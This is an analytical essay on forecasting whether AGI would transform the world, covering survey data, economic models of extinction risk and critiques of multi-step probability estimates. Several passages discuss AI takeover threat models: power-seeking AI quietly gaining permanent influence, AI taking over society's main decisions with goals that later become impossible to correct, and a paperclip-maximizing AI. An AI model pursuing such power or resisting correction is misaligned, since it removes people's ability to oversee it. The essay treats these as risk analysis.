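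The 60% is also harder to estimate than it looks. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the cases where it could raise living standards most. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be very powerful, with a 90% chance of explosive growth, or weaker, with a 30% chance, which averages to 60%. If the whole 20% risk of catastrophe falls on the powerful kind, the probability of explosive growth is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 42%, and adding the 20% gives a broad figure of 62%. A forecaster who estimates growth first and then subtracts catastrophe as if the two were unrelated would overestimate both figures by six points.

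### Ordinary growth until a sudden end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects world output to stay on its usual trend until an AGI abruptly ends the world. If he is right, the economy will never grow fast enough to meet a growth-based definition of TAI. He is nearly certain of this outcome, so his view implies a P(TAI|AGI) close to zero under that definition and close to 100% under the broad one.

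The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a more gradual change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, although he gives about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, so on this path the economy would pass a 15% growth test before the fastest changes, and probably before any catastrophe they caused. Both views allow for ordinary growth in 2026, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

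AI could also gain power without causing much growth or killing anyone. A commenter on the 43% forecast suggested that AI systems might mainly advise governments and stay out of the rest of the economy. Systems that sought power would pursue long-term influence more than output in the next few years. The commenter therefore thought the date after which people could no longer change course mattered more than whether growth had risen one, two or four years after AGI. Forecasters who use the broad definition should include this kind of permanent loss of control in their allowance for catastrophe, since forecasts of deaths leave it out.

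### How likely forecasters think it is

The most comparable estimates come from the XPT and from LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes. LEAP asked about a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

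| Forecasters | Event caused by AI by 2100 | Assumed AI progress | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | None | 0.38% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | Extinction | None | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | None | 2.13% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | More than 10% die | None | 12% |
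| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% die | Slow | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% die | Rapid | 10% |

Estimates of catastrophe that make no assumption about AI progress understate the risk if AGI is built, because they include futures in which nobody builds it. The survey after the XPT tried to correct for this. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without any assumption, and 1% if AGI or TAI arrived by 2070. Among domain experts, it was 2% without any assumption, 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, and 3% if TAI did.

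Differences in wording may partly explain the superforecasters' fourfold increase. The XPT question was about extinction caused by AI, but the later questions, as Hadshar quotes them, were about human extinction and named no cause. XPT superforecasters put extinction from all causes at 1% even without assuming AGI.

The experts gave a lower risk for TAI than for AGI. This fits the idea that some catastrophes would come before growth, since a world that had passed the survey's growth test for TAI would have survived long enough to grow. But only 23 experts answered, and the superforecasters gave 1% in both cases.

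LEAP's rapid scenario is the closest to what P(TAI|AGI) requires, though it assumes a stronger and earlier AGI than most definitions do. The experts' median probability of catastrophe was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If AGI arrived in 2030, about half of the risk would come more than 20 years later, when explosive growth might already have begun. A forecaster who accepts these medians should allow about 5%, not 10%, for a catastrophe in the first 20 years. If the chance of explosive growth without a catastrophe were 60%, P(TAI|AGI) would be 57% under the growth definition and 62% under the broad one.

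Other estimates vary far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project involving 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Metaculus users have little reason to predict extinction, because they could not receive points for being right.

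The XPT forecasters disagreed mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any workable way to kill everyone. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once. The sceptics' argument is a fairly good reason to doubt literal extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover that leaves remote villages alone.

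Some alarming estimates include much smaller catastrophes. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Losses of more than $100 billion, on the scale of Hurricane Katrina's, were enough to count as catastrophic. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Such events would not transform the world or stop growth by themselves, though some LEAP panellists expected them to serve as warnings that led to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity.

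### Growth models that include extinction

Economists have also calculated how much risk of extinction faster growth would be worth. In Jones's simplest model, using AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction *g* but kills everyone with probability δ. Society should go ahead as long as

δ × v < g

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the cost is 6% and society should proceed. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once.

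As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. How quickly this happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Society should then accept the 1% annual risk for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk has reached 33%. When the coefficient is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, by which point the total risk has reached 4%.

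Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. The highest risk worth accepting is as follows.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient above 1, welfare from consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they offset the risk of death directly. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is the worse of the two should accept less risk than the table allows.

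Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter limit. With a coefficient of 1.5, growth of 30% a year and welfare discounted at 3% a year, the highest acceptable immediate extinction risk is 0.28%. However, this result depends on today's consumption being about 47,000 times the minimum for survival, which would mean a person could live on a dollar a year. People that far above subsistence have almost nothing to gain from growth. If the ratio were 100, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%.

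Growiec and Prettner's description of the possible paths is more useful for estimating P(TAI|AGI). It starts from machines that outperform people at every economically valuable task. AI may then take over the main decisions in society. If it does, its goals may conflict with human welfare from the outset. If they are good at first, they may still be impossible to correct when circumstances change. Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with a 50% chance at each step, which gives a 25% chance of extinction soon after a takeover, a 12.5% chance of extinction later, a 12.5% chance of lasting prosperity and a 50% chance of no takeover.

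They expect explosive growth only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In their illustration, P(TAI|AGI) is 25% under a growth definition if the later extinction comes after decades of fast growth. It is 50% if any takeover counts as transformation. But the assumption that human decisions would prevent explosive growth seems too strong. People directed China's economy throughout its long boom, and even growth of 30% a year would leave them time to choose what to build.

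In the same model, an AI that cared only about making paperclips would still build factories and computers, so output would keep rising after the last person had died. Growth definitions leave open whether production without human buyers counts, so a forecaster who uses one should specify. If it does, some of the early extinctions would count as transformative under both definitions.

These models don't predict whether society will take the risk, but they suggest that a government would have good reason to restrict AGI if it believed LEAP's experts and saw little prospect of longer lives. The chance of restraint should therefore rise with the estimated risk of catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner doubt that such reasoning will decide the matter, because the choice may be made by a few political leaders and company heads who tolerate unusual risks and face strong competition.

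Spending on safety is another option. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting the welfare of future generations. Safety research counts toward GDP, so paying for it need not slow measured growth.

### Forecasts that assume a normal world

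Some forecasts assume that certain catastrophes won't happen. The 43% forecast assumes a roughly normal world, with no global catastrophe unless it is related to AI. It counts a catastrophe caused by AGI as a transformation, and gives a 90% chance that no such catastrophe will happen. To get a growth figure from this forecast, a reader has to remove the AI catastrophes. An unconditional figure would have to include the risk of all the others.

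If the other risks would prevent a transformation, the forecaster can add them back by multiplying P(TAI|AGI) by the probability that the normal world continues until the deadline. If that probability is 95%, a P(TAI|AGI) of 60% becomes 57%. Based on the XPT superforecasters' numbers, the correction for a ten-year period is about 1%, much smaller than the other uncertainties. If P(AGI) and P(TAI|AGI) both assume the same normal century, the forecaster should apply the correction once, to their product.

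An assumption that also excludes catastrophes caused by AI can hide a much larger disagreement. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60% chance of explosive growth in a normal world, but one puts the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe first at 1% and the other at 50%. Both would publish a figure of 60%. Without the assumption, their growth figures would be 59% and 30%, and their broad figures, which count catastrophe as transformative, would be 60% and 80%.

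## Combining the parts into one estimate

A forecaster who has judged growth, scarce tasks, regulation and catastrophe separately still has to combine those judgments into one probability. One method is to list the ways AGI could transform the world and calculate the chance that at least one happens. Another is to list the steps a transformation requires and calculate the chance that all succeed. People with similar beliefs can get very different answers from the two methods.

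### The 43% forecast

In the forecast that produced the 43% figure, Ben Snodin counted AGI as transformative if it caused a global catastrophe, caused extraordinary growth (above 20% a year), or changed the world's course in some way he had not foreseen. He put the chance of no catastrophe at 90%, the chance of no extraordinary growth at 70% if there was no catastrophe, and the chance of no other such change at 90% if neither of those happened. Snodin claimed no special expertise and spent about 40 hours on the forecast.

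P(not transformative) = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.57

P(TAI|AGI) = 1 − 0.57 = 0.43

The 43% divides up as follows.

| Outcome of AGI | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.1 | 10% |
| Extraordinary growth | 0.9 × 0.3 | 27% |
| Some other change of course | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 6% |
| No transformation | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 57% |

Snodin guessed that other people would put P(TAI|AGI) at about 90%, and thought the difference from his own estimate came from growth. The arithmetic supports this, because changing the 70% to 10% lowers the chance of no transformation to 8% and raises P(TAI|AGI) to 92%. Neither of the other two inputs could plausibly explain the difference alone. To reach 90% by changing only the risk of catastrophe, he would have to raise it from 10% to 84%.

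He admitted he had no strong arguments for the 70%. He had worked on an automated trading system and thought automating things was hard. Conversations with the economist Phil Trammell had given him the impression that new technologies very rarely produce such fast growth. He also half-remembered the economist Robin Hanson arguing that automation has continued at a steady pace for a long time, and he suspected other people were a bit naive.

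These are weak reasons for a conditional probability. If automation is hard, AGI will probably arrive late, but P(TAI|AGI) assumes that somebody has already built AGI. A commenter made much the same point about economists' usual arguments against fast growth, and added that Hanson was an odd authority to cite. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects complete substitutes for human workers to bring growth of over 400,000% a year, which means output would double about once a month. The difficulty of automation does matter if AGI can do only part of human work, because somebody then has to automate the rest.

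One critic, Carl Shulman, thought that even a 10% chance of no transformation would be a stretch. He predicted that anyone who tried to describe in detail a world with AGI but no transformation would run into contradictions or very implausible requirements. If Snodin's other inputs stay the same, a 10% chance of no transformation requires raising Snodin's chance of extraordinary growth from 30% to 88%.

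Part of this gap came from Snodin's definition of AGI, which he later accepted might be unusually weak. For the more capable AGI Shulman had in mind, Snodin would raise P(TAI|AGI) but probably also expect AGI to arrive later. The first change would make his forecast for TAI earlier and the second would make it later, so the forecast might hardly change.

Snodin's final forecast also implies a much higher P(TAI|AGI) than 43%. It gives a 43% chance of AGI by 2100 (the match is a coincidence) and a 37% chance of TAI, and 37 divided by 43 is 86%. The implied figure is higher because he gave his own reasoning only 20% of the weight and other people's forecasts 80%. When a commenter asked why he deferred so much to others on dates but so little on P(TAI|AGI), he explained that his 43% estimate of that probability was only an input to his own part of the forecast.

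The 86% is weak evidence that the people he deferred to expect AGI to be transformative. His own reasoning gave about a 20% chance of TAI by 2100, so the other forecasts must have averaged about 41%, almost the same as his figure for AGI. But some of them were forecasts of AGI. He included a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and used its answers as dates for TAI. Doing this implicitly sets P(TAI|AGI) to 100%.

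### Ten steps by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead list the steps that a transformation requires. They estimate the probability that by 2043 machines will do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. The probability they give each step assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
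| Bring the running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Build enough chips and power stations | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

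Some of these numbers come from smaller calculations. For chips and power, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider seven equally likely levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. They give a 98% chance of building enough at each of the two lowest levels and less than 1% at each of the two highest. The average over all seven is 46%. They also assume that a severe depression occurs about every 200 years, which gives a 10% chance of one in 20 years, and that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043.

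The last five steps are the derailments. The chance of avoiding all five is 38%, which reduces the forecast from 1.1% to 0.4%. If AGI counts as achieved once the world is on course to complete the first five steps by 2043, a reader could treat the 38% as P(TAI|AGI) with a 2043 deadline. The 38% accounts for much the same risks as separate allowances for regulation and catastrophe.

The derailments matter so much because of the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will more likely than not arrive in the last five years, when even a short delay could push it past the deadline. They also point out that the risks from rare events add up. An event that happens once a century on average has an 18% chance of happening within 20 years, and the chance that at least one of five such events happens over the same period is 63%. Using the same framework,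 they think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

### Objections to the ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. The steps need a geometric average of 79% for the result to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. Their average is 58%. They respond to the objection that the method ignores alternative paths by saying that the steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AGI. Another objection is that their probabilities don't properly assume success at earlier steps. They say they accounted for this by raising their estimates of the risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, and lowering their estimate of the risk of natural pandemics, to fit a world on its way to AGI.

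Critics thought some of the probabilities still fitted today's world better than the future the estimate assumes. The war estimate depends heavily on a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but the fifth step assumes an enormous expansion in chip production, which would probably then depend less on Taiwan. Sanders, who works at OpenAI and replied to many of the critics, accepted that the estimate might rely too much on where factories are now. Another reader thought a depression was much less likely in an economy where AI already did a fifth of today's tasks, and that perhaps one financial crisis in ten, rather than one in two, would substantially delay AGI.

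These corrections make little difference to the total. Even if the world were certain to avoid all five derailments, the forecast would rise only to 1.1%.

The timing of the steps is also unclear. If the first five have only about a 1% chance of success by 2043, they would probably succeed just before the deadline, if at all. A critic argued that this would leave almost no time for a later derailment, so a 62% risk was far too high. Sanders replied that the derailments would come earlier, and that the 62% is the chance that something would push the world off a path that otherwise led to transformative AGI by 2043. This makes the numbers coherent, but some of the reasons for them assume that AGI already exists, such as that rivals might start a war because another country had it. Sanders answers that AGI would exist for quite some time before it was cheap and capable enough to transform the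 economy.

Christiano disagreed with the structure of the forecast. He saw the 70% for war as a reason to expect AGI later rather than as a separate event, and thought the list should also include reasons to expect it sooner. He argued that good results in one area can make up for poor results in another. For instance, smarter AI can work with worse robots, and more efficient algorithms need fewer chips.

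Christiano compared the forecast's method to judging whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. If the quantities are independent and normally distributed, their sum is above average half the time, but all five are above average only 1 time in 32. Sanders replied that the forecast multiplies conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that this doesn't help, and he is right about his example. The mistake there is requiring all five to be above average, and conditional probabilities don't correct it. Because the quantities are independent, each conditional probability is still 50%, and the five still multiply to 1 in 32.

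This objection applies best to the technical steps. Efficient enough algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, but not for a law that kept AGI out of most workplaces.

Other critics thought the steps were too closely related to estimate one by one. For example, if AGI needs little computation, it will be cheap to run and the world will need fewer chips. Sanders agreed that the technical steps are massively correlated, but said that the 46% for chips and power already allowed for this. That figure may not allow for enough of the correlation, because it includes cases where AGI needs more than a billion wafers, which are hard to reconcile with a running cost below $25 an hour. If only the three lowest levels of need were possible, the probability for chips and power would be 94%.

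The forecast also lists events that could derail AGI, but not events that could speed it up. One critic suggested three: an international race, a scientific breakthrough made by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that greatly increased investment. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world on course for transformative AGI by 2043, the forecast would rise to 14.5%. Sanders conceded that he and Allyn-Feuer had not given such scenarios explicit probabilities and that it would be very reasonable to do so.

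The table shows how far each change would move the forecast.

| Change to the forecast | Transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Chips and power at 94% | 0.8% |
| No risk of derailment | 1.1% |
| First two steps certain | 1.7% |
| Running cost at 80% | 2.0% |
| Three events that speed AGI up, at 1% each | 3.3% |
| The same three events, at 5% each | 14.5% |
| First two steps certain, running cost at 80%, chips and power at 94% | 17% |

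The critic's 5% figures are guesses, and the critic accepted that if AGI misses the deadline by decades in most possible worlds, speeding it up enough would be much harder than delaying it. But giving each event even a 1% probability raises the forecast eightfold, so a forecast of 0.4% is very sensitive to any route it leaves out.

The estimate changes much only when a forecaster corrects several steps together. There might be good reason to do that if AI greatly sped up its own development, since this would improve algorithms, lower costs, and advance robots and perhaps chip production together. Sanders and Christiano agreed that this was probably their largest disagreement. Sanders thought that automating half the work at OpenAI, which then had about 400 employees, would be like having 800 employees, useful but not revolutionary. Christiano expected automated research to bring AGI radically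 closer. METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence for Christiano's view, but is also close to the doubling that Sanders thought would not be enough.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics thought the ten-step forecast made an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's original numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

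The initial 2% may have been reasonable, because Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely erred by keeping 50% for each of the last two stages. If Trump passed the first four, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in the last two should have been higher.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky names three causes of the fallacy. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook alternative routes, so they treat some stages as necessary when they aren't. They also prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

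jefftk defends the method itself. Businesses use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers, and jefftk says that it works much better there than guessing the final rate directly. Those businesses can check each stage against thousands of earlier visitors, however, and nobody has data on earlier AGIs. The underlying formula is also correct for any events *A*, *B* and *C*:

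P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The later terms are hard to estimate when the events share a cause, as the obstacles from scarce tasks may. If five steps each have an 80% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If a single cause decides all five, that chance is 80%, because once the first step succeeds, the others are certain to succeed too.

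This matters for P(TAI|AGI) because extraordinary growth could require AGI to overcome several obstacles, such as unfinished physical work, slow experiments, shortages of chips and energy, legal limits and slow adoption. The table combines an assumed 80% chance of overcoming each of these five obstacles with Snodin's figures for catastrophe and other changes.

| Relation between the five obstacles | Chance of overcoming all five | P(TAI\|AGI) |
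|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 46% |
| AGI is equally likely to be strong (95% for each obstacle) or weak (65% for each) | 44% | 55% |
| One cause decides all five | 80% | 84% |

The first row is close to Snodin's own estimate, and the last row is close to what he thought other people believed. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the size of every obstacle and still differ by nearly 40 percentage points.

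The middle row is more realistic than either extreme. A strong AGI could design robots, choose better experiments and do much of its own installation, so several obstacles would shrink together. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to be more likely to regulate as AGI gets closer, so the machines best able to overcome the other obstacles might face the strictest laws. A forecaster can allow for both effects by estimating the obstacles separately for strong and weak AGI, then averaging the results, weighted by how likely each kind is.

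### Lists that raise the estimate

Each additional requirement lowers the probability of a transformation unless it is certain to be met, and each additional way to be transformative raises it unless that way is impossible. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many separate routes to an outcome and adds them up, so the total can be far too high. People rarely write out such a sum. More often, they call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the overestimate implicit.

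Snodin's calculation shows how easily this could happen. He gave all unforeseen changes of course a combined 10% chance. Suppose he had instead listed five, such as AI control of governments, a decisive military advantage, a radical extension of human life, mass persuasion and the creation of digital minds. If he had given each a 10% chance and treated them as independent, P(TAI|AGI) would have risen from 43% to 63%, even if he had learned nothing new about AGI.

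The chance that AGI is transformative in at least one way is lower if the possible ways share a cause than if they are independent. With three ways that each have a 30% chance, the chance of at least one is 66% if they are independent, but 30% if all three depend on the same breakthrough and so happen together or not at all. AI control of governments and a decisive military advantage probably share a cause, since both require very capable AI that people trust with important decisions.

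One check is to estimate a whole category before dividing it up. jefftk used a chain of steps to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. The first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and jefftk revised the model after seeing that total. The same check would show that the five 10% guesses are too high as a set, because together they imply a 41% chance of an unforeseen transformation, about four times Snodin's estimate for the whole category.

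## Inferring the probability from separate forecasts

Many forecasters publish one probability for AGI and another for TAI without giving the chance of TAI if AGI arrives. A reader can try to estimate that chance by dividing P(TAI by a date) by P(AGI by the same date). The 86% from Snodin's final forecasts is such a ratio. The method requires no opinion about robots, laws or wars, but the ratio can differ greatly from P(TAI|AGI) and can even exceed 100%.

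### What the ratio measures

TAI can arrive by a date *T* in a world that also has AGI by then, or in one that doesn't. Dividing the probability of each case by P(AGI by T) gives

implied ratio = P(TAI by T | AGI by T) + P(TAI by T and no AGI by T) ÷ P(AGI by T)

The last term is zero if TAI requires AGI. If narrower AI could also transform the world, the term is positive and the ratio overstates the conditional probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2060 and, if it does, a 50% chance of having transformed the world by then. If AGI doesn't arrive, the forecaster gives narrower AI a 10% chance of having transformed the world by 2060. P(TAI by 2060) is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%, and the ratio is 65% instead of 50%. Because the last term can't be negative, the ratio is an upper limit on the conditional probability for the same deadline.

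The deadline causes an error in the other direction if the question is whether AGI will *ever* transform the world. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2100, and a transformation always follows exactly 20 years later. The true probability that AGI transforms the world is then 1. By 2100, the probability of AGI is also 1, but the transformation will have happened only if AGI arrived by 2080, which has a probability of 50/70, so the ratio is 71%. By 2060, AGI has a probability of 30/70 and TAI only 10/70, so the ratio is 33%, and by 2050 it is zero.

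| Years from AGI to transformation | Ratio for 2050 | Ratio for 2060 | Ratio for 2070 | Ratio for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% | 75% | 86% |
| 20 | 0% | 33% | 50% | 71% |

Every number in the table comes from a forecaster who is certain that AGI will be transformative. The error is largest when the deadline falls soon after AGI first becomes likely, as it does in many forecasts for 2040 or 2050.

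A reader who knew the delay could correct for it by using an earlier date for AGI. With a 20-year delay, dividing P(TAI by 2060) by P(AGI by 2040) gives 100%, as it should. But forecasters disagree widely about the delay. If the reader assumed 10 years when the forecaster assumed 20, the corrected ratio would be only 50%.

Late effects and transformation without AGI can also cancel out. A ratio of 60% could come from someone who thinks AGI is certain to transform the world, but slowly, or from someone who thinks AGI will probably do little but that narrower AI may do a lot.

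### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known pair of forecasts comes from the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other large risks. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. The incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

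One question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a certain year that AGI exists. Hadshar reports these medians.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts (on AI) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The superforecasters' median date for a single system to pass the adversarial Turing test and the other three tests of ability was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Both groups were very unsure. The superforecasters' 90% range, for example, ran from 2035 to 2120.

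None of these questions was about TAI. The Institute asked about AGI and TAI by the same year only in its follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023 without rewards or discussion. For that survey, it used the strong definition of AGI as cheap substitutes for all human labour (or something comparably profound), and defined TAI as growth above 15% in a year. The Institute also asked separately whether output would ever grow that fast by 2100.

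| Forecasters | AGI by 2070 | TAI by 2070 | Implied ratio | Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 13% | 3.8% | 29% | 3% |
| All experts (58 or 59) | 25% | 16% | 64% | 10% |
| Domain experts (23) | 20% | 15% | 75% | 5% |

On these figures, domain experts think AGI is more than twice as likely to be transformative as superforecasters do. But the last column gives reason to doubt all three ratios. The third and fifth columns are about the same event. If it happens by 2070, it has also happened by 2100, yet every group gave the later date a *lower* probability. Domain experts gave 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100.

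Some people must have contradicted themselves, because the use of medians can't produce this result on its own. If each person had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the group's median would have been at least as high too. Perhaps people took "transformative AI" to mean something broader than the definition, but answered the question about growth by thinking of the past two centuries, when the world economy never came close to growing 15%.

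The ratio depends heavily on which answer the forecasters believed. If they believed their growth answers, their probability of TAI by 2070 can be no higher than 3% for superforecasters, 10% for all experts and 5% for domain experts. The ratios would then be at most 23%, 40% and 25%, and the large gap between superforecasters and domain experts would almost disappear.

### Why the ratio for 2100 is so low

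The people who answered the follow-up survey had also made forecasts for 2100 in the tournament. The superforecasters among them gave a 74.9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then, and a 2.75% chance of growth above 15%. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 4% for superforecasters, 20% for all experts and 29% for domain experts, although only ten experts, five of them domain experts, answered the growth question.

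Most of the fall from 29% to 4% comes from the change in the definition of AGI. A straight line between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2070. That is more than three times the 13% chance they gave to cheap substitutes for labour by the same year. With 42% as the denominator, the ratio for 2070 is 9% instead of 29%. It falls further by 2100 because the forecast probability of AGI keeps rising while that of fast growth goes down, even though an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date.

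The same group's forecasts about computing imply something similar. The Institute put some of them into Cotra's biological-anchors model and got about a 35% chance that a project could afford to train a transformative model by 2070. The superforecasters gave TAI itself a 3.8% chance. The 35% figure depends partly on Cotra's assumptions about how much computation such a model would need, which the calculation kept. But the gap suggests that many of the superforecasters expected powerful AI to exist for a long time without causing explosive growth.

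### Ratios of medians

Each of these ratios is one median divided by another, which is different from the median of the individual forecasters' ratios. An example with three imaginary forecasters shows how much the two can differ.

| Forecaster | AGI | TAI | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Median | 40% | 9% | 90% |

The ratio of the medians is 9/40, or about 23%, even though two of the three forecasters think AGI is 90% likely to be transformative. B gave the median forecast for AGI and A gave the median for TAI, and neither thinks AGI is 23% likely to be transformative. A similar split could underlie the XPT's 29%, but the published medians are not enough to check.

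Past accuracy gives little reason to prefer one group's ratio over another's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered less than three years, so even if one group had done clearly better, it would not necessarily be better at forecasting 2070.

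### A ratio above 1

More recent forecasts come from LEAP, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. At the time of the paper, the panel had 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer a set of questions every month. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

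In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach Level 9 or 10 on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040 (24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10). Agriculture is at Level 9, so the 35% is a reasonable stand-in for P(TAI by 2040).

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that it happens by the end of 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These forecasts imply that the probability of AGI by the end of 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%.

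Dividing 35% by 20% gives 1.75. Allowing for the extra year to 2040 raises the probability of AGI to about 22% and lowers the ratio to 1.6. A conditional probability can't be above 1, so the two forecasts must differ in some way that the division doesn't account for.

The experts may expect a transformation without AGI. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform top professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that did most scientific research but made a poor judge or psychotherapist would not meet that definition, but it might still matter as much as agriculture did. The following beliefs are all consistent with a 20% probability of AGI and a 35% probability of TAI.

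| Chance of Level 9 or 10 by 2040 if AGI arrives in time | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 0% | 44% |

The two published figures are compatible with any value of P(TAI|AGI) from 0 to 100%, so they don't exclude the bottom row. That row is still hard to believe, because a more capable AI should not be less likely to transform the world.

The AGI question also depends on the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which may happen well after AGI arrives, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests. If the panel took five years to reach a majority, the forecast would count some worlds where AGI exists by 2040 as worlds without it.

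Another difference is that the impact figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians. Murphy and colleagues explain that they use averages when each person divides 100% among several options, because the averages still add up to 100%. A minority with extreme views can raise an average a great deal. If 30% of experts gave Level 9 or 10 a 90% chance and the rest gave it 10%, the average would be 34% but the median only 10%. Dividing that median by 20% would give 50%.

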